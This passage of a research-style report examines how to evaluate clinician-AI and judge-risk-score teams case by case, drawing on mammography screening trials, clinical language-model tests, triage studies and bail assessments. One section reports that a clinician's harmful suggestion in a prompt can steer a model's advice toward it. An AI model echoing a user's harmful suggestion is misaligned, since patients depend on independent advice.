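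To sort cases into the eight patterns, the evaluator has to save the answer the clinician saw, because running the model again later could give a different answer and put the case in the wrong row. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, two identical runs of one model disagreed on only 2.8% of answers, but that is more than half the size of a 5% correction opportunity.

Suppliers also replace models. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Instant as a substantial step forward on health questions. OpenAI released that model in May 2026, two months after GPT-5.3 Instant, so a crossover study that began in March could have had a different model in its second session. The old results are not safe to reuse even if the new model is more accurate, because clinicians who have learned where the old model fails may keep overruling the new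 one on cases that it now gets right.

### What to report

Ferrario and colleagues propose a checklist for human-AI teams that covers the interaction protocol, each component's performance, the cost of the interaction and how updates are handled. The table adapts the checklist to claims about single cases.

| Item | Minimum to report |
|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | Who gave it, whether before the advice or in a separate session, and how often readers change their answers without AI |
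| AI's judgement | The output as the person saw it, the model version and settings, and the share of repeated runs that differ |
| Final decision | When the person saw the advice, and whether they could reject it or give a third answer |
| Reference answer | Its source, the share of cases without one, agreement within any panel, and whether the panel saw the AI's output |
| Patterns | Counts for all eight, overall and for each important group of patients |
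| Benchmarks | The team's loss and both benchmarks, with margins of error that allow for repeated readings by the same people |
| Harm | The share harmed if the design pairs decisions on the same case, or its lower and upper limits if not |
| Sample | How the evaluators chose the cases, and any weighting back to ordinary frequency |
| Cost | Extra time per case, including second opinions |
| Updates | Any change of model during the study, and which later changes require a new one |

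## Medical diagnosis

Ferrario puts medical diagnosis among the workflows that need the case-level benchmark, but diagnosis includes both population screening and individual diagnosis. In population screening, a programme applies one reading procedure to everyone it invites, most of whom are healthy. Its managers judge the procedure by the cancers it finds, the women it recalls for further tests and the *interval cancers*, which are discovered between screens. In individual diagnosis, a clinician weighs the evidence about one patient and, if unsure, can order another test, ask a colleague or wait. She can often find out whether she or the AI was right before she treats anyone, whereas a screening programme can find out only by recalling women, most of whom turn out not to have cancer.

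### Replacing or directing the second reader

In Britain, Germany and Sweden, two specialists normally read every mammogram. In Britain and Germany, a panel decides whether to recall the woman if the two disagree, and at some centres also if both want to recall her. British programmes call this step *arbitration*.

AI can take over the second reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD study one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). AI can also act as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another part of ScreenTrustCAD, in which scans above a set risk score went to the panel even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This applies the either-flags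 rule to panel referrals. Two radiologists still read every scan, so this saves no reading time.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one read each of the others. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women, who were randomly assigned to this procedure or to standard double reading in 2021 and 2022. The first row of the table comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

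| MASAI | AI-supported | Standard | Comparison (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Ratio 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | P = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | P = 0.88 |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support (82 against 93) and 44% less reading for radiologists. Chance could easily produce a difference of 11 cancers, so the trial did not establish a reduction. It was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did so narrowly, as the upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase.

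The rise in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to patients. Sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found, so the AI group's figure is roughly 6.4 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women divided by the sum of those 6.4 and 1.55 interval cancers. AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Some are valuable early finds, but others may be tumours that would never have caused harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping anyone.

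These average-level results are all strong evidence that a programme can adopt the procedure without losing accuracy overall. They don't show how many women were worse off because their scan had one reader instead of two. The limits a randomised trial can place on that number are too wide to be useful here. Of the 82 women in the AI group with an interval cancer, standard reading might have caught the cancer earlier in anywhere from none to all 82.

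The software's scores give some idea of who was at risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the software in a retrospective cohort. The version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under MASAI's rule, a single reader would have examined the other 12.9% and still found many of them. With the newer version, 6.5% would have had a single reader.

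### PRAIM and the scans that AI calls normal

The German PRAIM study is larger than MASAI, but its design is weaker. Two radiologists read each woman's scans. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) compares 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used AI support and 201,079 for whom neither did. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

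The radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for the scans the software had tagged as normal and switched to their usual viewer for the rest. This left the control group with more of the suspicious scans, so the researchers dropped their original analysis and reweighted the data so that both groups had a similar mix of radiologists and AI tags.

| PRAIM, per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
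|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |

The results depend heavily on the weighting, which more than doubles the gain in detection from about 8% in the raw figures and turns a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. The researchers also ran their method on a placebo comparison, where it should have found no effect. The estimate was 0.8%, but the interval of −9.9% to +11.6% leaves room for a fair amount of remaining bias. The gain in detection is easier to believe because MASAI also found one.

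PRAIM is more useful than MASAI for case-level questions because Eisemann and colleagues counted what happened when the radiologist and the AI disagreed. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert prompting her to look again. Radiologists saw this alert for 2,233 scans and changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That is true only if the second reader had also judged the scan normal, and the definition of an accepted alert covers just one reader. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 scans for which radiologists rejected the alert. Those women had no further tests, so only follow-up over two to three years can provide a reference answer.

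Radiologists also disagreed with the software about some of the 154,891 scans in the AI group that it had tagged as normal. They recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated the results if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group (4.9% to 29.9%), recalls would have been 15.0% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read. The automated version does well on these averages, but it would have missed the 20 cancers that the radiologists found, while sparing 1,885 women without a cancer diagnosis a recall.

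Automation could miss more than the 20 cancers that radiologists found in scans tagged as normal, because the tag itself may have made them less careful. They spent a mean of 39 seconds on these scans and 67 seconds on the others. In the control group, where radiologists read without the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had rated normal. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. The gap may be due to chance, since the numbers are small, or to other differences between the groups. A screening programme could check by hiding the tag from radiologists on a random sample of these scans. The sample would need tens of thousands of scans, because radiologists found only one cancer in every 4,000 to 8,000.

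### Cancers that the second reader would have found

Evaluators need both human readings and the AI's reading of the same scan to count the cancers that a replaced reader would have found, and they can get all three by running the AI on old scans. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google system on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services and followed up cancers for 39 months. They then simulated replacing the second reader with the AI. One human plus the AI caught 231 cancers that two humans missed, but missed 40 that two humans caught. The researchers rated 35 of those 40 as high risk.

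The net gain of 191 cancers is a good reason to prefer the AI as second reader if the simulated gain holds in practice, but the 40 also justify looking at what the human readers saw. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* covers 26 cancers on which the AI and human readers had disagreed. Those that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that the humans missed. This fits the finding by Kelly and colleagues that their system's advantage was largest for tumours of 20 to 30 mm. A programme that replaces a reader with AI may therefore detect more large tumours but miss some small ones, though 26 cases are too few to be sure.

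The simulation also left out the people who make the final decision. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested the same Google system on 45,602 women from two British centres and asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate. In the table, "before" means that at least one of the two readings recommended recall, and "after" means that the arbitrators upheld the recall.

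| Share recalled | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Women without cancer (44,879) | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

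The first row most directly answers the question about replaced readers. Of the 352 cancers that the original screening had found, the first reader and the AI together missed about three. The original human readers score 100% because the row contains only cancers they had found.

Before arbitration, the human and AI pair flagged many more of the cancers that would otherwise have appeared later, but arbitration removed most of this advantage. The final detection rates were 7.8 per 1,000 women with AI and 7.6 without, a difference that chance could explain. Across all cancers, sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without. The arbitrating pairs overruled the AI's recommendations to recall 93 women who had cancer.

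Counting these as 93 correct answers that people discarded would overstate the loss. Expert annotators had marked the position of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of these cases, the AI had not marked the cancer correctly, so it seems to have flagged the right woman for the wrong reason. A radiologist who examined the suspicious area on such a scan would have had good grounds to dismiss it. In another 24, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else, so these dismissals are more likely to have been avoidable errors. An evaluator can distinguish the two groups only by recording positions as well as yes-or-no answers.

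With the AI as second reader, arbitration also spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall. It missed about 117 cancers that one of the two readings had flagged, so about 33 healthy women were spared for each cancer missed. Without arbitration, the programme would recall every woman flagged by either reading, including 11.8% of women without cancer. Some of the 117 cancers were years away from diagnosis, so a recall might not have found them.

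The number of these disagreements depends on the AI's threshold, which may not suit new scans. When Kelly and colleagues ran their system silently at 12 London sites, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. They had set the threshold using scans from 2016. After they adjusted it, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A programme using the original threshold would have sent its panels far more scans than the retrospective results suggested.

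### Physicians and language models

Diagnosing a patient usually involves several decisions, such as which tests to order, which drugs to start or stop and when to see the patient again. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tests AI advice on such decisions using 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists in ten fields. Physicians used language models to help list 4,249 possible actions for these patients, and three physicians rated each action for benefit and harm. An AI system can do badly by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out a necessary one.

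In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wants to continue the treatment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro called a cautious second attempt reasonable.

Among 20 language models and four tools that search the medical literature before answering, the share of cases in which the answers had potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The four search tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing for any patient would have had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

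These case counts are more informative than an average score, but they do not measure counterfactual harm. An omission by the AI harms the patient only if the physician would have thought of the missing action on her own but drops it because the AI didn't mention it, or if she relies on the AI's plan without making her own. If she writes her plan first and uses the AI only to add to it, most of the severe errors in the test would do no damage. The same model could therefore be dangerous in one clinic and useful in another. Wu and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates of harm to real patients, partly because their automatic grader often counted an implied action as missing.

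The definition of severe harm varies between studies too. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three raters agreed. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used the same World Health Organization scale but took the more severe rating when two raters disagreed, so the two studies' rates are not comparable. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) replaces the physicians with a panel of language models, which makes large tests cheaper, but the panel may miss the same dangers as the model it is judging.

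Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in April 2026 with 101 American generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six patients. For two patients they could use only conventional resources, for two they could also consult OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and for two they could use any tool they liked. On average, the physicians wrote better plans in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources only. They still scored below several leading models alone, so the physician-AI teams failed the average-level test.

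The chat records help explain why. Physicians who used the chat sent an average of 1.8 messages per patient, and they often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. This resembles the low uptake of good advice in Campagner and colleagues' seven clinical datasets. If the physicians had added every suggestion from the chat to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' plans and what GPT-5.4 suggested in these short chats. The combined plans might not outscore GPT-5.4 when it receives the whole case and an instruction to be thorough.

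The study could not calculate the case-level benchmark for these physicians because none of them planned the same patient's care both with and without AI. A chat also makes it hard to identify the AI's own answer. *Clinician input steers AI* tested models on published cases with a clinician's harmful suggestion in the prompt. As its title indicates, clinician input can pull a model's advice in either direction. If a physician mentions her suspicion in the first message and the model agrees, that agreement is weaker evidence than a second opinion from someone who hasn't heard her view. Also running the model on the patient's record alone would give evaluators an AI answer formed without the physician's input.

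### Where the case-level benchmark belongs

A screening programme has to choose one procedure for everyone it invites before it sees their scans. The average-level comparison fits this choice, as long as the programme gives missed cancers more weight than unnecessary recalls and waits until it can count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. The case-level benchmark would be a poor minimum standard, because the arbitration results show that even experienced pairs of readers find it hard to tell which of two readings to believe.

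Counts of disagreements are still useful to the programme because they show where human reading finds cancers. In PRAIM, a single reading of all the scans tagged as normal would take about 1,680 hours at 39 seconds each, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers found. Readers of the remaining scans needed about 1.2 hours per cancer. A programme short of radiologists could use these figures to decide whether the 20 cancers justify the reading time, which it could not do from the detection rate alone.

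Individual diagnosis is different because a clinician can order another test to get the missing information. In the earlier example with 10,000 scans, the clinician and the AI disagreed on 1,200. If the hospital gave those 1,200 patients another test that is right 95% of the time, it would diagnose 9,640 patients correctly, compared with 9,200 for the AI alone and 9,700 for the oracle. A perfect test would match the oracle. The case-level benchmark is therefore a realistic target. The hospital would need 1,200 tests to make 440 fewer errors than the AI alone, which is worthwhile if the test is a cheap blood test but probably not if it is a risky biopsy.

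As with the either-flags rule, the clinician has to record her own view before she sees the AI's. The further test doesn't help the 300 patients whom both the clinician and the AI misdiagnose, because nobody has a reason to order it.

For treatment plans, even the case-level benchmark can be too easy. Suppose a patient needs four actions, and the physician lists two of them while the AI lists the other two and one of hers. The physician has missed two actions and the AI one, so the case-level benchmark is one missed action. A physician who merges the lists misses none and beats the benchmark. Ferrario's limit on selectors doesn't apply, because she is building a new plan instead of choosing between two. Merging can be risky, because the AI's list may also contain something harmful, so she has to judge each addition. A hospital would learn more by checking which necessary actions are missing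 from the final plan, and whether the physician or the AI had proposed them, than by asking which plan was better overall.

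## Triage

Triage means deciding how urgently each patient needs attention when staff cannot see everyone at once. In emergency departments, nurses give each new arrival an urgency level, usually on a five-level scale such as the Emergency Severity Index or the Manchester Triage System. In radiology, software can reorder the *worklist*, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. Chatbots and symptom checkers advise the public on whether and how soon to seek care. *Under-triage* means rating a patient as less urgent than she is, and *over-triage* means rating her as more urgent.

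| | Emergency department | Radiology worklist | Advice to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Complaint, vital signs, a nurse's brief assessment | A scan that nobody has read yet | The person's own description, sometimes with test results |
| Output | An urgency level | A place in the reading queue | Where to seek care and how soon |
| Cost of under-triage | A patient gets worse in the waiting room | A radiologist reads an urgent scan late | Someone with an emergency stays at home |
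| Cost of over-triage | Sicker patients wait longer | Other urgent scans wait longer | An unnecessary visit |

Evidence about one form of triage does not transfer easily to another. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes emergency triage, where AI may improve early risk assessment, from patient-facing tools, which mainly direct people to care.

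### Two patients and one clinician

Ferrario lists triage among the workflows that call for the case-level benchmark. If evaluators score only each patient's urgency level, the benchmark works as it does in diagnosis, because a nurse can give every patient the right level. But staff use the levels to decide whom to see first, and they cannot see every patient in a queue first.

Suppose patients A and B arrive together, and the only clinician on duty needs 20 minutes for each. The triage nurse would put A first, and the AI system would put B first. Each patient's loss is the number of minutes they wait.

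| Wait in minutes | Patient A | Patient B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's order | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| AI's order | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Better wait for each patient | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The case-level benchmark is zero, but no order can achieve it, because one of the patients always has to wait 20 minutes. In diagnosis, a further test can bring a team closer to the oracle, but here even perfect knowledge of both patients would not help. In Ferrario's formula, the loss on a case depends only on that case's prediction and label, but a patient's wait also depends on who is ahead of her.

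### Comparing whole orders

Evaluators can instead compare whole orders by the total harm they expect from waiting. Let $c_j$ be patient $j$'s expected harm per minute of waiting and $s_j$ the number of minutes the clinician needs for her. If all the patients arrive together, the total for an order $\pi$ is

$$H(\pi) = \sum_j c_j\,W_j(\pi), \qquad W_j(\pi) = \sum_{k\ \text{before}\ j} s_k.$$

Suppose A has a 20% chance of having an emergency and B has a 5% chance, and each minute of delay does one unit of harm in an emergency and none otherwise. The expected harm is 1 unit in the nurse's order (0.05 × 20) and 4 units in the AI's (0.20 × 20). The nurse's order is the best possible, but she would still lose marks on the case-level benchmark for B's wait.

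Comparing adjacent patients gives the best order for a longer queue. If $i$ is directly ahead of $j$, swapping them changes nobody else's wait. It adds $s_j$ minutes to $i$'s wait and takes $s_i$ off $j$'s, so total harm changes by $c_i s_j - c_j s_i$. The swap reduces total harm only if $c_j/s_j > c_i/s_i$. Total harm is therefore lowest when the clinician sees patients in descending order of $c_j/s_j$, the harm per minute of waiting divided by the length of the consultation.

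This rule can put a less urgent patient first. In one example, patient A has a 20% chance of an emergency and needs 60 minutes, while patient B has a 5% chance and needs 10. The rule multiplies each patient's chance of an emergency by the minutes they wait, and picks the order with the lower total. The nurse's order, with A first, scores 3 (0.05 × 60), and the AI's, with B first, scores 2 (0.20 × 10). With twelve patients like B, the rule would make A wait two hours behind all of them despite her one-in-five chance of an emergency, because her wait scores 24 (0.20 × 120) and making all twelve wait for her would score 36 (12 × 3).

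A department that finds this unacceptable needs a separate limit on missed emergencies, for example

$$P\bigl(W_j > 15 \text{ minutes} \mid j \text{ has an emergency}\bigr) \le 2\%.$$

It can then choose the triage method with the least total harm among those that meet the limit. The limit also helps when harm does not grow steadily, as when a stroke patient becomes ineligible for a treatment after a few hours.

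Labelling every patient an emergency won't meet the limit. Suppose one of ten patients has an emergency and each consultation takes 10 minutes. She is seen immediately if the nurse labels only her an emergency, but waits 45 minutes on average if the nurse labels all ten that way and the clinician sees them in random order. The either-flags rule has the same drawback in a queue, because its false alarms delay the real emergencies.

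Case-level evaluation works for triage if each case is a whole queue. Suppose patients A, B and C need 10 minutes each, and each minute of waiting causes them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 units of harm respectively. The nurse's order A, C, B and the AI's order B, A, C each cause 7 units of harm, so the benchmark for this queue is 7. A team that only chooses between the two orders cannot do better. If the nurse keeps A first but follows the AI's order in putting C last, the order becomes A, B, C and the harm falls to 5. Evaluators can make this comparison on past shifts by simulating the queue under each order, once they know who was seriously ill.

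### Emergency departments

Nurses make many triage errors without AI. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, a study protocol, cites error rates of 14.5% to 33% even with validated triage systems. But there is little evidence that AI support improves patient outcomes. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a review, included only six studies, with 146 to 22,272 patients each.

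The most striking result comes from a single-author trial, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), which randomised 18,000 adults equally to an AI-supported system, the Emergency Severity Index or the Manchester system. Complications affected 4.42% of patients in the AI group and 10.25% in the Manchester group. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47).

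These effects are very large for a change in the order patients are seen. The interval is also suspiciously narrow. With two groups of 6,000, estimating an odds ratio that precisely would normally take around 500 deaths. That would mean about 4% of the adults died in the department, an extremely high rate for ordinary emergency visits. Other hospitals should wait for a replication before relying on this trial.

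Most other studies compare predictions. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study of nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals, in which a model and more than 500 nurses predicted which patients would need admission. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve its accuracy. But admission is a poor measure of urgency. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and go home the same day, while a patient with a stable fracture may need admission but can safely wait.

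Agreement with physicians is another common measure. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave 53.1% of children the same triage level as a physician. ChatGPT 4o matched the physician for 76.1% of children and Grok 3 for 47.0%, though both models are now old. The comparison doesn't show what nurses would do with ChatGPT's advice, or which levels would have kept the children safer.

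An older experiment comes closer to testing how well a model orders patients. According to HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024), a language model picked the more acute of two patients in 88% of 500 pairs, and a physician did so in 86%. Pairs are a sensible unit, because total harm in a queue is a sum over pairs of patients. But the percentage counts all mistakes equally, even though putting a sprain ahead of a heart attack does far more harm than swapping two sprains.

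### Radiology worklists

Worklist software either moves suspicious scans to the front or shows a notification and leaves the order unchanged. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises a review of 38 studies in which reordering cut turnaround time by 43.7% and notifications cut it by 7.6%. The average time saved ranged from 4.3 minutes for brain haemorrhage to 29.7 minutes for chest diseases.

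How much time triage software can save depends on how long scans waited before it was introduced. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes a hospital deployment in which the median time to detect a brain haemorrhage fell from 512 minutes to 19. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* reports that in emergency settings, where scans already moved quickly, software reduced the mean report time for haemorrhage only from 75 minutes to 69.

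Some studies test AI triage together with other AI features. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* compares a first-come, first-served session with one in which AI both prioritized the chest X-rays and helped write the reports. It measures waiting time separately from report-writing time, which evaluators need in order to credit the right feature.

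Reordering scans doesn't give radiologists more time to read them. If all scans take equally long to read, the average wait stays the same, and any time saved for some patients is added to the waits of others. Suppose 100 scans are waiting, each takes 5 minutes to read, and ten show a haemorrhage. The AI flags nine of the ten, along with nine of the other 90, and the radiologist reads the flagged scans first.

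| Average wait in minutes | First come, first served | AI order |
|---|---|---|
| Nine haemorrhages that the AI flags | 247.5 | 42.5 |
| One haemorrhage that the AI misses | 247.5 | 292.5 |
| All ten haemorrhages | 247.5 | 67.5 |
| All 100 scans | 247.5 | 247.5 |

The AI order is much better in total, but the patient whose haemorrhage the AI missed waits 45 minutes longer than she would have without it. Published figures can leave out patients like her. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* cites a study of lung clots found by chance in cancer patients, in which the median turnaround fell from several days to 91 minutes. The 91-minute figure covers only the scans the software correctly flagged. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* lists the handling of missed cases as an open question. A hospital could start by reporting waits for missed cases separately and capping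 how long any unflagged scan can wait.

### Advice to the public

A chatbot can give everyone the right advice, because telling one person to go to hospital doesn't require it to tell another to stay at home. The best available advice for each person is therefore an achievable standard, and a case-level test makes sense. Advice to some people delays care for others only when it sends many people to the same clinics. A health service that offers a chatbot to a whole population would have to count those delays too.

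In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it that month with 60 written cases. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether someone had played the symptoms down or up, which gave 960 responses. The chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department at once.

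The system chose the correct triage level in about 66% of responses to cases with a single right answer. In emergencies, it under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), always to the 24-to-48-hour level. In nonurgent cases, it over-triaged the patient in 64.8% of responses, but never to the emergency department.

The 51.6% error rate comes from only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets would give a rate of 17%, so the result depends heavily on the choice of emergencies. The five ketoacidosis errors are still worrying. All occurred when the message included laboratory results, and in some the chatbot cited the milder values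 as reassuring.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company also said that it had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would do worse, because they leave out symptoms that the written cases included.

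*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the objection some support. The researchers ran the same 60 cases, without the variations, on six other models and changed the wording of the question and the form of the answer.

| Question and answer | Right level, all cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
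| Original wording, exam-style answer | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than 6 points while the share of missed emergencies tripled, so an evaluator who saw only the first column would have missed the main effect. The scale is partly responsible because it has no same-day level. In free text, the models typically told emergency patients to see someone the same day and to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms returned. The graders scored this advice as 24 to 48 hours. A physician on the team also disputed that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department immediately.

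The replication did not test ChatGPT Health, so it doesn't clear the product. It also cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring, because each format produced new answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests with scripted replies to the chatbot's questions, which would address OpenAI's objection directly. OpenAI announced Health in ChatGPT in July 2026 (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*), so the January results describe an earlier version of the product.

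Other chatbots make the opposite trade-off. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested 112 psychiatric cases on a similar four-level scale. The chatbots chose the right level 53% of the time, less often than ChatGPT Health did in its test, but they under-triaged only 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In 763 of their 786 errors, they rated the case as too urgent. They reported high confidence in their ratings for all 23 missed emergencies, so sending low-confidence cases to a person would have caught none of them.

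The newest models still differ in triage accuracy. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test using respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference level in 77.3% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70.7% and Grok 4.1 in 63.3%. ChatGPT under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 8 and Grok 11. Those counts are too small to rank the models with much confidence.

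None of these tests recorded what people would have done without the chatbot, or what they did after reading its advice. People do not always follow that advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews one study in which 53% of the people the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. The review found no serious harm that researchers attributed to AI triage, but under-triage rates ranged from 2% to 17.2%, and studies of a few hundred people can easily miss rare harms.

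A case-level test needs both of those missing entries. Suppose 100 people have an emergency and 60 of them would go to hospital anyway. The chatbot tells half of those 60 and half of the other 40 to go, and tells the rest to wait. If everyone obeys, 50 go. The chatbot has helped 20 people who would have stayed at home and harmed 30 who would have gone. If it only urged people to go sooner, and never told anyone who was planning to go that they could wait, 80 would go, but it could no longer spare healthy people an unnecessary trip.

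## Court decisions and administrative review

Errors are harder to count in court decisions than in medicine. A hospital usually finds out how ill a patient was, even if it treated her too late, but a court that keeps a defendant in jail never finds out what he would have done if released. People also disagree about what counts as an error in a court decision. In decisions about benefits, the law often determines the right answer, and an official can check it against payslips.

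### What a bail judge sees

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. She can release him on his promise to return, require a deposit first (cash bail), or sometimes refuse release. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score that dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges. The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history to rate his risk of missing a court date and his risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. It also includes a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

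Judges see more than the formula uses, but often not much more. In the four Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, judges decided without a hearing, using only the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history they looked up online and, in some cases, the PSA.

If a defendant is released before trial, the court can later see whether he missed a hearing or was arrested again, though an arrest is only a rough proxy for a new crime. If he stays in jail, the court can't learn whether he would have done either. When a judge sets cash bail, the court can observe these outcomes only for defendants who pay it, and some can't.

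### Meehl's broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard argument for sometimes overruling a formula. If a formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Broken legs are too rare for the formula's designers to have included them, but a broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles whether he will go.

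A bail file can also contain a fact that undermines the risk score but that the score doesn't take into account. For example, a defendant may have a high score because he missed three hearings, while the file shows that he was in jail in another county on all three dates.

Most unusual facts are much weaker than this. Suppose the formula gives a defendant a 90% chance of appearing in court, and the judge considers needless detention and a missed hearing equally bad. She should detain him only if some further fact $F$ brings his chance of appearing below 50%. By Bayes' rule, this requires

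$$\frac{P(F \mid \text{will miss court})}{P(F \mid \text{will appear})} > \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9,$$

where both probabilities refer to people with the same score. The fact must be more than nine times as common among those who will miss court as among those who will appear. If the judge considers a missed hearing three times as bad as needless detention, the ratio still has to exceed 3. An address in another state is unlikely to come close.

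In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, Meehl's "broken legs", and that their wrong departures outnumber their right ones. Campagner and colleagues would call this a failure of human correction, which they found in four of their seven clinical studies. A judge can therefore be right to override the score for the man with the missed hearings and still do worse than the score across all her overrides.

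### Overrides by 62 bail judges

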